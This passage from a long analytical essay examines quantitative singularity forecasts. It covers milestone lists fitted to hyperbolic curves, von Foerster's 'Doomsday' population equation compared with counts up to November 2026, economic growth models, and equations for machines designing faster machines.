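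Korotayev's first equation predicts transition dates that we can now check. The wait for the next transition should be the time left until 2029 divided by 2.054, so each wait takes up about 49 percent of the remaining time. The last milestone on the Modis list, the Internet and the human genome, is dated 1995, which puts the next four transitions in 2011, 2020, 2024 and August 2026. The gaps after that would be fourteen months, seven months and less than four months.

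Starting the count in 2000 also gives about four transitions by December 2026. Integrating the formula over those years as a continuously rising rate gives 2.054 × ln(29/2.07), or a little over five. The results differ because Korotayev assigns each interval's average rate to the date the interval began, although the rate keeps rising throughout the interval.

Few people would list four or five events since 2000 as important as farming and the industrial revolution. Modis has added one, artificial intelligence. His milestone for 1900 combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. By that standard, smartphones, gene editing, large language models and AI agents would together make one milestone, or two at most.

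This count is evidence against the equation, but it doesn't show that little has changed. The equation treats all milestones as equally important. If artificial intelligence turns out to matter more than printing or steam, a list that gives each one entry won't show the difference.

### Choosing and merging events

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), the American computer scientist Jaron Lanier asks whether the trends in such lists are real or appear only because the milestones were chosen arbitrarily. Korotayev had similar doubts when he first saw the work of Modis and Panov, and he began to take their lists seriously only when both lists fitted nearly the same curve. He still has many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their milestones.

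Some of Modis's milestones combine separate events under a single date. One, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion with the first trees, insects and reptiles, although these events span more than 200 million years. Another, dated to 54.6 million years ago, combines the first primates with the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, although the asteroid struck 66 million years ago.

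Errors of this size hardly affect the fit. If the equation were exact, the time left before 2029 would always be 2.054 times the interval to the next milestone. With Modis's dates, this ratio ranges from 1.3 to 3.0, so some intervals are about 50 percent longer than the equation predicts and others are about a third shorter. R² is still 0.999 because the rates on the list differ by a factor of more than a hundred million, and an error of 50 percent is tiny compared with that range.

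If 27 dates were placed independently and at random on a logarithmic axis between ten billion years ago and 1995, so that each tenfold stretch of time was equally likely to receive a date, the same kind of fit would typically give an R² of about 0.97. The R² of 0.999 should therefore be compared with 0.97 rather than with zero.

The real lists are therefore more evenly spaced than random ones, but a compiler who merges neighbouring events into one milestone would also produce this even spacing. Most of the scatter around the line comes from random dates that fall close together, and merging removes these short gaps.

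The comparison assumes that a list contains steadily fewer events further back in time. This may be because events really have become more frequent, or because people know and care more about recent ones. Bacteria left few traces of their innovations, while there are many books about the twentieth century. If important events had always happened at a constant rate, but the chance of an event being listed was inversely proportional to its age, the list would follow Korotayev's equation exactly, with the endpoint at the date the compiler drew it up. If the compiler also hesitated to call very recent events milestones, the fitted endpoint would fall a little later, as it does for both lists.

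Richer records can hardly explain all of the apparent shrinking of the intervals. Stone tools survive very well, and they show that toolmakers in the distant past kept to the same designs for tens of thousands of years. No one thinks archaeologists have overlooked cities, alphabets and engines from that time. So the second of the six claims, that the intervals have shrunk, is probably right. But the record can't settle how fast they shrank, and the endpoint depends on that rate.

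### Straight lines that always end now

Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before his book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that major inventions should be arriving about a week apart. He agreed with Kurzweil about intelligent machines but asked where all these inventions were.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly generalized the objection in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), an essay from his online book The Technium. He argued that a chart with two logarithmic axes always seems to show a singularity at time zero, which is the present. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, the singularity would have appeared at 1800. An ordinary time axis has a similar problem, because an exponential curve looks nearly vertical at whatever date the chart ends. If the chart is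 extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical becomes flat. Kelly concluded that the singularity is an illusion that moves forward with the present.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". A logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future, so he had meant the charts to show only that change had accelerated in the past. He rejected any date read off them, despite the title "Countdown to Singularity". He agreed with Kelly that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that its effects differ. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the Internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The network changed the world ten years later when it grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, although the curve looks the same on a chart.

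Kelly's argument works against exponential growth, where every date is like every other. It doesn't work in the same way against a hyperbola, whose doubling time shrinks. Korotayev also avoided the fault in Kurzweil's axes, because he didn't fix the endpoint at the present but let the data determine it. Only a few of the data can do so, however. For a milestone a million years old, it makes no difference whether the endpoint is 2029 or 2129. If we keep the constant 2.054 and take Modis's more recent intervals one at a time, each gives its own endpoint:

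| Milestone | Date | Years to the next | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 440 BC | 997 | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome, zero and decimals | 560 | 901 | 2411 |
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

The date 2029 is a compromise between the last three rows. Billions of years of evolution help establish the shape of the curve but have almost no effect on its end date. In 1800, Franklin would have had only the first three rows, which give an endpoint anywhere from 1611 to 2411.

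Somebody writing in 1800 would also have had a different list, with several entries for the eighteenth century, where Modis has one, and the endpoint would have moved closer to 1800. Adams did something like this in 1909, when he treated the dynamo and the discovery of radium as signs of a new phase of thought and calculated that the end was twelve years away. Panov first presented his results in November 2003 and got an endpoint of 2004. These few cases are what we would expect from Kelly's argument, but they can't prove that the endpoint always falls soon after the time of writing.

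Kelly's point is about the curve and doesn't rule out a sudden change. A reader commenting on a 2026 repost of the essay objected that a phase transition, such as water freezing, can be abrupt even when the temperature falls smoothly. An unsigned reply, apparently from Kelly, agreed that such a transition could come "any day now".

### Do independent lists agree?

Accused of selecting events arbitrarily, Kurzweil argues that the straight line doesn't depend on his choices. He plotted fifteen lists of key events together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The compilers disagree about events and dates, so the dots form a thicker band, but it follows the same line.

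The fifteen lists are less independent than they might appear. Two are Modis's own, and ten of the others are among the sources from which he compiled his milestones. One of those ten is a private communication from the biochemist Paul Boyer. The consolidated list therefore summarizes much the same material rather than separately confirming it.

Korotayev has a stronger case, because Modis and Panov used no source in common. Modis relied on Western works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists writing in Russian. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date on both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, with little correspondence between them. Korotayev finds it astonishing that such different lists give endpoints only two years apart, though he admits that such a close match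 must be partly coincidence.

The disagreement about events can also count against him. If two people choose mostly different events and still get the same curve, the curve may not depend much on which events really were the great transitions. Using separate sources guards against copying, but the sources can still share a bias. Russian and American geologists divide the past into the same eras, with older eras lasting longer, and historians everywhere write more about recent centuries. Both lists also date from around 2000, so they share a vantage point. A better test would compare lists compiled in 1800, 1900 and 2000 without any theory of acceleration in mind, to see whether they give the same endpoint.

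A list's starting point also matters. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, describes how development in the universe slowed during the first few billion years after the Big Bang. A list with many entries for the early universe would therefore begin with intervals that grow longer, and leaving out the Big Bang, as Kurzweil did, helps to keep the line straight.

### Modis's S-curve

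Modis, whose list supplied the endpoint of 2029, believes that the acceleration is over. He defines the complexity a milestone adds as its importance divided by the time until the next milestone. Since he gives every milestone the same importance, this is the same quantity as Korotayev's rate. But Modis plots it against the milestone's number on the list, not its date. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the total complexity can then be read as either the first half of an S-curve or a sequence that ends in a singularity.

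Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic (S-shaped) curve. The name "exponential" is misleading here because complexity rises by a constant factor per milestone, not per year. The intervals between milestones then shrink by a constant factor, so the series has a finite endpoint. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. The gaps between those dates are seven and three years, so if the gaps kept halving, the series would end around 2021. In a later update of his article, Modis observed that none of the three milestones had appeared. The logistic curve put the next milestone around 2033, and he thought it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

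On the logistic curve, each milestone after the midpoint adds less complexity than the one before, so the intervals grow longer again. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) puts the curve at 50.1 percent of its final height in 1990. Modis argues that growth slows because societies rein in runaway trends, as they did with deadly car accidents and overpopulation, though not always on purpose. The opponents of nuclear power in the 1980s, for example, may have been reacting to how fast it was growing rather than to the technology itself.

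An S-curve starts out like an exponential, so only the latest intervals can show the difference. Modis's last three are 125, 50 and 45 years. The last one runs from the 1950 cluster, which includes the transistor and nuclear energy, to the Internet in 1995. If the intervals had kept halving, it would have been about 25 years, and most of the evidence for a slowdown is that it was 45. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer as a separate event between those two milestones. Adding it to Modis's list would split the 45-year interval and remove most of the slowdown.

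*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts AI as the latest of 14 major milestones since people tamed fire, comparable in importance to the Internet. By that count, the milestone arrived years before 2033, later than the exponential curve predicted but earlier than the logistic curve did. The paper's new fit again puts the peak of complexity at about the present, and the next milestone of similar importance around 2050 to 2052. Modis (2026) repeats that the peak may be now, and compares the curve with the rise and fall of the world's population growth rate.

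Modis's method cannot yet measure how much complexity AI, the newest milestone, adds, because that depends on the date of the next one. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* therefore uses data for the 13 milestones before AI and a forecast for AI itself. If the next milestone does come in 2050, AI will have added less complexity than the Internet did. If it comes in 2030, AI will have added several times as much, and the peak will not have been where Modis puts it.

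## World population, economic growth and the date of 13 November 2026

World population can be counted, whereas a list of milestones depends on its compiler's choices, so a population forecast can be publicly proved wrong. The best-known one came due last month. In *Doomsday*, published in *Science* in November 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot of the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department calculated that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

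Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so the birth rate minus the death rate falls as the flies multiply, and their number levels off in an S-curve. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that creatures who can communicate may escape this. People form coalitions, and a large coalition may cope with nature better than a small one. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with population instead of falling. Their assumption is a case of the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r with r above 1, and its solution is

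N = K/(t∗ − t)^k,

where N is population, t∗ is the endpoint, and K and k are constants (this k is not the one in the growth equation).

To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and left out any that seemed to be copied from another source. The best fit had t∗ = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = 179 billion and k = 0.99. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. K is the population the formula gives for one year before the endpoint. Because k is so close to 1, the curve is almost a plain hyperbola. The formula gives one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before the endpoint.

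"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, Kelly's objection that the singularity always seems to be now doesn't apply to this curve, since Charlemagne's endpoint would have been at least nine centuries ahead of him. But the article doesn't show these calculations, and no one in Charlemagne's time had an estimate of world population. The formula also gives absurd results for the distant past, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

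### The forecast and the count

The table compares the formula with the midyear counts in the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*, extended where necessary with the yearly rates in the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Record (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.02 | 7 percent too low |
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.06 | 11 percent too low |
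| 1993 | 5.56 | 5.56 | none |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.85 | 3.6 times too high |

For its first three decades, the notorious doomsday forecast was too cautious. It matched the count in 1993 and then quickly went wrong.

On 13 November 2026, world population was a little over 8 billion, and many governments were worrying about too few births. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the Newsweek reporter Alice Gibbs (2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the exact date a joke. Cohen also pointed to the forecast's margin of 5.5 years, which runs until May 2032. But even if we move the endpoint to May 2032 and leave the other constants unchanged, the formula gives about 33 billion people for last month, which is still far too high.

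Von Foerster and his co-authors probably didn't expect the forecast to come true. Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the article with von Foerster, calls it tongue-in-cheek. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026), he writes that the article was meant to show that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Alan MacEachern, a historian who went through von Foerster's papers, notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted in print that the article was partly a performance.

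Cohen's main criticism is that von Foerster "didn’t allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". The equation doesn't allow for this, but the article does, ending with a proposal for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady. According to the article, this would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, possibly through taxes and legislation. A woman in Nova Scotia wrote to von Foerster that women would solve the problem themselves if the law and their doctors let them, and he replied that he agreed. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that the birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. China used coercion on a huge scale, but in most countries the birth rate fell mainly because of couples' own decisions.

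### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues offered only a loose argument about coalitions to explain their curve. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions. Everyone can benefit from all of them, because one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Better technology then feeds more people, who have more ideas.

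The finite endpoint follows in a few lines. Let A be the level of technology, and let N people work a fixed amount of land. Their output is AN^α, with α below 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. Output per person is then A/N^(1−α). Following Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows until output per person falls to the subsistence level, s, so

N^(1−α) = A/s.

Population therefore grows 1/(1−α) times as fast, in percentage terms, as technology. The growth rate of technology is gN, where g is each person's contribution. Combining the two gives

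dN/dt = cN², with c = g/(1−α).

Therefore 1/N falls at the constant rate c. For a starting population of N₀, this value reaches zero after a finite time, 1/(cN₀) years, at which point N is infinite.

Kremer checked the central prediction, that the growth rate rises in proportion to population, against estimates going back a million years. It held fairly well until the 1960s. He also used a natural experiment from about ten thousand years ago, when the ice sheets melted and rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. The model implies that larger regions, which could support more people, should have advanced further by the time Europeans crossed the oceans around 1500. The Old World was ahead of the Americas, which had cities and farms, and the Americas were ahead of Australia. Tasmania had even simpler technology,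 and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the prediction, but five regions are a small sample, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suited to farming.

### Why growth left the curve

In Kremer's equation the growth rate is cN, so the time left is one divided by the current growth rate. A population growing at 2 percent a year is 50 years from its endpoint. If growth stays on the hyperbola, this calculation gives the same endpoint every year. The World Bank's growth rates give these:

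| Year | Growth rate | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.12 percent | 2010 |
| 1975 | 1.86 percent | 2029 |
| 1993 | 1.59 percent | 2056 |
| 2024 | 0.96 percent | 2128 |

The endpoint has moved back by 118 years in 61 years. Johansen and Sornette's date of about 2052, from 2001, fits the same retreat.

The table also shows why the 1960 formula seemed to work for so long. According to MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. From 1962 to 1974 population grew faster than the formula required, which put it ahead of the formula's predictions. Every year since 1975 it has grown more slowly than the formula required, but the lead took until 1993 to disappear, so the change in growth did not show in the totals for almost twenty years.

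The world population growth rate stayed slightly above 2 percent through most of the 1960s and then declined. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, which uses United Nations estimates, puts the peak at 2.3 percent in 1963. Growth had surged because medicine and sanitation cut death rates quickly while birth rates stayed high, and it slowed when birth rates fell too.

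Kremer's loop works only if extra income leads to more people. That was roughly true while most families lived near subsistence, because better-fed parents had more surviving children. It stopped being true when parents could expect nearly all their children to survive, when contraception became reliable, and when women could earn more outside the home. Oded Galor and David Weil added another reason in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000). Fast technical progress makes schooling more valuable, so parents have fewer children and educate them longer. In their model, accelerating technical progress eventually breaks the link between income and population.

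Income can't be the whole explanation, since the economist Fernández-Villaverde (2026), in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, finds the recent decline in fertility concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. He blames modern life more generally, which makes it easy to have no children and hard to have a third. An analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) concludes that humanity is probably already having too few children to replace itself. Population will keep growing for a while because so many people are young. The United Nations projection in Our World in Data's *Population Growth* peaks at about 10.3 billion in 2084.

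### A few sudden jumps

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that growth ever followed one smooth curve. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years under industry. Each period multiplied output by a few hundred before a much faster one took over. Over a long enough time span, this sequence resembles hyperbolic growth.

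Hanson calculated that another jump of similar size would make output double in days or weeks. He was tentative about this conclusion because he had only two jumps to go on. World output now doubles in a little over twenty years, not six, and a jump from that rate would give a doubling time of one to four months.

Hanson's model has an endpoint only if the jumps to new growth modes continue forever, and nobody has given a reason to expect that they will. If they did, the endpoint would come soon. For example, if each period lasts eight doublings and each doubling takes a hundredth as long as in the period before, the lengths of the periods form a geometric series with a ratio of 1/100. All the periods after the next one would together last about one percent as long as the next one.

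The farming era should show which model fits better, because Hanson's growth rate is constant there while the hyperbola's rises. Between the years 1 and 1500, population almost quadruples under the 1960 formula and roughly triples under Hanson's doubling time of 909 years. Most modern estimates show it little more than doubling, which is closer to Hanson's figure but doesn't match either well. These estimates are partly guesswork. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the figures before 1500 are too unreliable to establish a steady acceleration, and that a single great speed-up around the industrial revolution fits the data about as well.

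### An endpoint with chance built in

A formula like von Foerster's treats every departure from the curve as measurement error. David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted a model in which history could have gone differently. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BC to 2019. His equation has the same feedback as the hyperbola, but random shocks push output up or down at every moment. The shocks accumulate, and because a larger economy grows faster, a lucky century brings the endpoint closer, while a plague or a long war delays it.

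The model therefore produces a distribution of endpoints, with a median of 2047, instead of a single date. Unlike the older formulas, it also let Roodman measure how surprising each period was, given everything before it. Growth was faster than the model predicted during the industrial revolution and has been slower in recent decades. Independent shocks shouldn't produce such long runs on one side of the forecast, which suggests that something is missing from the model. The fall in birth rates is an obvious candidate.

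Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth makes it look. He did not expect output to become infinite. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the same feedback could end in collapse.

### Cancelled in 1960?

In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued that growth was hyperbolic for most of history because wealth produced people, people produced ideas, and ideas produced wealth. Around 1960, rising wealth stopped speeding up population growth. Technology kept improving, but at a roughly steady rate, and growth became exponential. AI could make growth hyperbolic again, because if a computer can do a researcher's work, money can buy more researchers without the twenty-five-year wait for people to grow up.

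But the supply of researchers kept growing after 1960, as rich countries sent a growing share of their people into research and China and others joined them. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that research effort in the United States has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity has grown no faster than before. If so, the step from researchers to ideas has weakened too. Adding researchers would then restore hyperbolic growth only if their number rose faster than ideas became harder to find, which is the condition Ord gives for AI research.

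Charles Jones presents a pessimistic counterpart to Alexander's argument in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), showing that if people are the only source of ideas and their number shrinks permanently, living standards stop rising. There is little sign of this so far. In *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Straus reports that a 2026 working paper by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott found that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP. A summary from MIT concludes from the past 70 years that technology and policy will matter as well as demography. This is reassuring about ageing, but it hardly tests Kremer's mechanism, because a country with few births can use ideas from elsewhere, and a fall in births takes decades to reduce the number of researchers.

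### Looking for an approaching singularity

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, asked what signs of an approaching singularity would appear in ordinary economic statistics. He counted growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity, so growth did not have to become infinite. His argument in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that he published in revised form in 2021, depends on whether information can replace other things.

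Computing keeps getting cheaper. If consumers respond by spending a growing share of their income on it, the fast-improving part of the economy eventually dominates and overall growth speeds up. If they spend a shrinking share, the slow-improving parts, such as housing and care, hold growth back. Among producers, machines that can replace workers should raise the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and productivity should grow faster and faster.

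Most of Nordhaus's tests were negative. Capital's share of income was rising in the United States, as the hypothesis requires, but so slowly that the threshold would be about a century away. Productivity growth was not accelerating. His data end before the current generation of AI, and his method extrapolates from past trends, so it would miss a break that had not yet begun, just as it would have missed the coming Industrial Revolution if applied in 1750.

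A break might show up earlier in financial markets, because investors trade on what they expect. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth, or saw less chance of extreme outcomes, whether extinction or vast wealth. The result rests on a few releases that predate the strongest systems.

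World output shows no sign of approaching a finite endpoint. It grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1960s. In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund estimated growth at 3.3 percent for 2024 and 3.2 percent for 2025, about a sixth of Nordhaus's threshold for a singularity.

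## Machines that design faster machines

Falling birth rates weakened the feedback loop between people and ideas, but machines might restore it. The speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones, provides a cause for the shrinking intervals that the lists of milestones show but don't explain.

Ray Solomonoff, an American computer scientist who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting on artificial intelligence, put the idea into equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). The price of computing power was then halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that this pace depends on the number of computer scientists. An artificial research community as large as the human one would therefore double the total, and prices would halve every two years.

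Let c be the size of the whole community, with the human community counting as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac,

where R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. The constant A is 0.173, which makes prices halve every four years as long as c stays at 1. Money buys machine researchers, they make computing cheaper, and the same money then buys more of them. The two equations combine into

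dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

However small the spending, the c² makes the community infinite at a finite date, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If one year's spending could buy an artificial community as large as the human one at the starting prices, the infinity point comes after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it comes after 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21.5.

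Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. He thought ten thousand such machines would match the world's computer scientists. The machines would have cost $100 billion then, but $100 million by 2025. If $10 million a year were spent from that date, the infinity point would come around 2036.

He thought infinity was "a bit high" but expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold. In his equations, most of that growth comes at the end. The community takes more than five years to double and almost ten to grow tenfold, then reaches a hundred times its original size six weeks before the infinity point. By then the price of computing would be halving every two weeks.

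### Two years, one year, six months

When he was seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) reduced the argument to a few lines on the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. He wrote that computing power doubles every two years, then changed this to every two subjective years. Machines that think twice as fast do two years of work in one year of clock time. Two days later he announced a longer essay, "Staring Into the Singularity", which used the same doublings and arrived at the year 2021.

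The clock starts when machines match human researchers:

| Doubling | Clock time it takes | Time left before the endpoint | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 times human |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year | 4 times |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months | 8 times |
| 10th | 34 hours | 34 hours | about 1,000 times |
| 21st | 1 minute | 1 minute | about 2 million times |

Each row takes the machines two years of their own time, and infinitely many rows fit into four calendar years. If each improvement took effect at once instead of at the end of a row, the endpoint would come after 2.9 years under the same assumptions.

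The argument has several premises. A fixed amount of research must be enough for each doubling. Machines must be able to do that research, and must do it faster in proportion to their speed. No other part of the cycle can take a fixed amount of time, because the 21st doubling would require designing, manufacturing and installing a new generation of computers in a minute. Finally, physics must always permit another doubling. Past doublings don't establish any of these premises, because people produced those doublings, and human brains stayed the same speed throughout.

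Moravec worked out how the change from human to machine research might look. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, and assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W. People add knowledge at a steady rate, here 1, and computers add it in proportion to their speed:

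dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1).

In these equations, time is negative until the endpoint at t = 0. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, progress speeds up surprisingly little until the last few years before the endpoint. When machines contribute a tenth as much as people, progress is only 10 percent faster than with people alone, yet the endpoint is less than seven years away. When machines contribute as much as people, progress is twice as fast and the endpoint is two years away.

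Moravec thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic". He had been picturing independent inventions, such as a better sorting method and a better circuit, whose benefits multiply. In practice, a new invention often makes an old one obsolete. He therefore tried weaker assumptions and was surprised that the endpoint remained even when speed grew only as the square of knowledge. It disappeared when speed grew in direct proportion to knowledge. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he extended this to the equation dA/dt = kA^r, which has an endpoint for any r above 1. But none of his equations includes a delay between learning how to build a faster computer and having one.

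### Faster thought and better thought

Vinge distinguished speed from intelligence with the example of a dog that thinks a million times faster but still can't play chess. Alexander Chislenko made the same point about simulated insects in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He wrote that if we could model an insect's mind today and had a million times the memory and speed in forty years, we would have "a lot of very fast insects".

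The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. He then combines the two in an example where each machine needs two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. After four years of clock time, both speed and intelligence would have passed every finite level.

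Within this example, Chalmers also considers gains in intelligence that shrink from 10 percent to 5, then 2.5, and so on. If speed kept doubling on schedule, it would still become infinite after four years, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level.

To rule this out, the argument for an intelligence explosion needs what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and finds it fairly plausible. He observes that even among people, a relatively small difference in ability separates Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, from an average person, who would have designed nothing of importance. The example suggests that small differences can matter a great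 deal at the human level, but it is little evidence that they still matter at every level above it. Turing also had the work of other mathematicians to build on.

Speed alone would still be a large change. A researcher of ordinary ability running a thousand times faster than a brain would complete a forty-year career in about two weeks. Chalmers expects that a big gain in speed combined with a limited gain in intelligence would produce at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people or machines might decide not to build the next generation.

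### More work for every doubling

The most obvious objection, which Hanson raised in 1996, is that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky replied in a few lines that repeated doublings of speed would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty.

The argument doesn't hold as it stands, because each doubling of speed may need more research than the one before. If it needs twice as much, machines that are twice as fast take just as long to do it, so every interval lasts two years and the result is ordinary exponential growth. If it needs more than twice as much, the intervals get longer.

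Hanson developed the objection in his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so later years of education add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job and then more slowly. Engineers had used better and better computers for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, because their design tasks got harder as their tools improved.

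The history of chips lets us estimate how much harder each doubling gets. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that a doubling now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Over some 21 doublings, that is about 14 percent more research for each doubling than for the one before. Putting this into Yudkowsky's example raises the interval ratio from 0.5 to 0.57 and moves the endpoint from four years to about four years and eight months. That rise in difficulty is much too small to stop a speed explosion, if everything else in the argument holds. The estimate favors the argument, though, because it ignores the rising cost of chip factories and assumes that difficulty keeps rising at the same modest rate.

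AI software may offer an easier route, since using a better algorithm doesn't require building a factory. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) find that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows. In their model, AI systems able to do all the research could therefore overcome its growing difficulty and produce far more advanced systems within months, even on a fixed stock of computers.

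### Waiting for factories and experiments

The fixed stock of computers is also one of the main obstacles that Eth and Davidson discuss. A million fast researchers with too few computers would spend much of their time waiting to test their ideas. They would also have to wait for training runs, which is one reason Ord expects generation time to have a minimum.

A small fixed delay weakens the argument much more than the growing difficulty of research does. Suppose a doubling takes 24 months, of which 21 are design work and three are manufacturing. Faster machines halve the design time with every generation, but manufacturing always takes three months. The intervals are then 24 months, 13.5, 8.25, 5.6 and so on, approaching three months. There are three doublings in the first four years, whereas without the delay there would be infinitely many. After ten years there have been 26, compared with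 five at the old pace. This is an enormous acceleration, but it settles into exponential growth and has no endpoint.

The philosopher Max More predicted something similar, "a Surge, not a Singularity", in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He argued that a mind of human ability running at great speed would still have to wait for the results of its experiments, find money and work with slower people. He pointed out that companies had used computers for decades but productivity had only recently begun to improve, because companies first had to reorganise their work around the machines.

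Yudkowsky later made a similar point about chips in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 essay. He asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or could use ones from 2018. He guessed that the 18-month doubling time would change by about a month either way, because computing speed wasn't what limited them. This shows how little we can infer from the speed of the tools, though it doesn't refute the speed explosion, in which the engineers themselves run faster too.

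Vinge expected the jump in speed to come from simulation, which could replace some slow experiments. Simulation works best where people know the underlying laws well, as they do for circuits, and less well for a new drug or manufacturing process, where experiments are meant to reveal something that nobody could have put into the simulation.

Hardware has limits too. Solomonoff called the continued fall in the price of computing the critical part of his equations. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits had in turn kept the price falling, but he admitted he had only faith that undiscovered technologies would continue the trend. Nick Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that Moore's law would stop being a reliable guide long before computers reached any absolute physical limit. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but argues that human brains are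 probably nowhere near the limit. If so, the intelligence explosion would eventually stop, but perhaps only after machines had far surpassed us.

### The 1998 debate over steepness

Hanson's *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) collects fifteen messages from a September 1998 debate among the Extropians about how steeply progress would rise. Vinge had claimed that because computers can run simulations faster than brains, progress would look almost vertical to people. Hanson objected that growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains had not become any faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century with little effect on growth.

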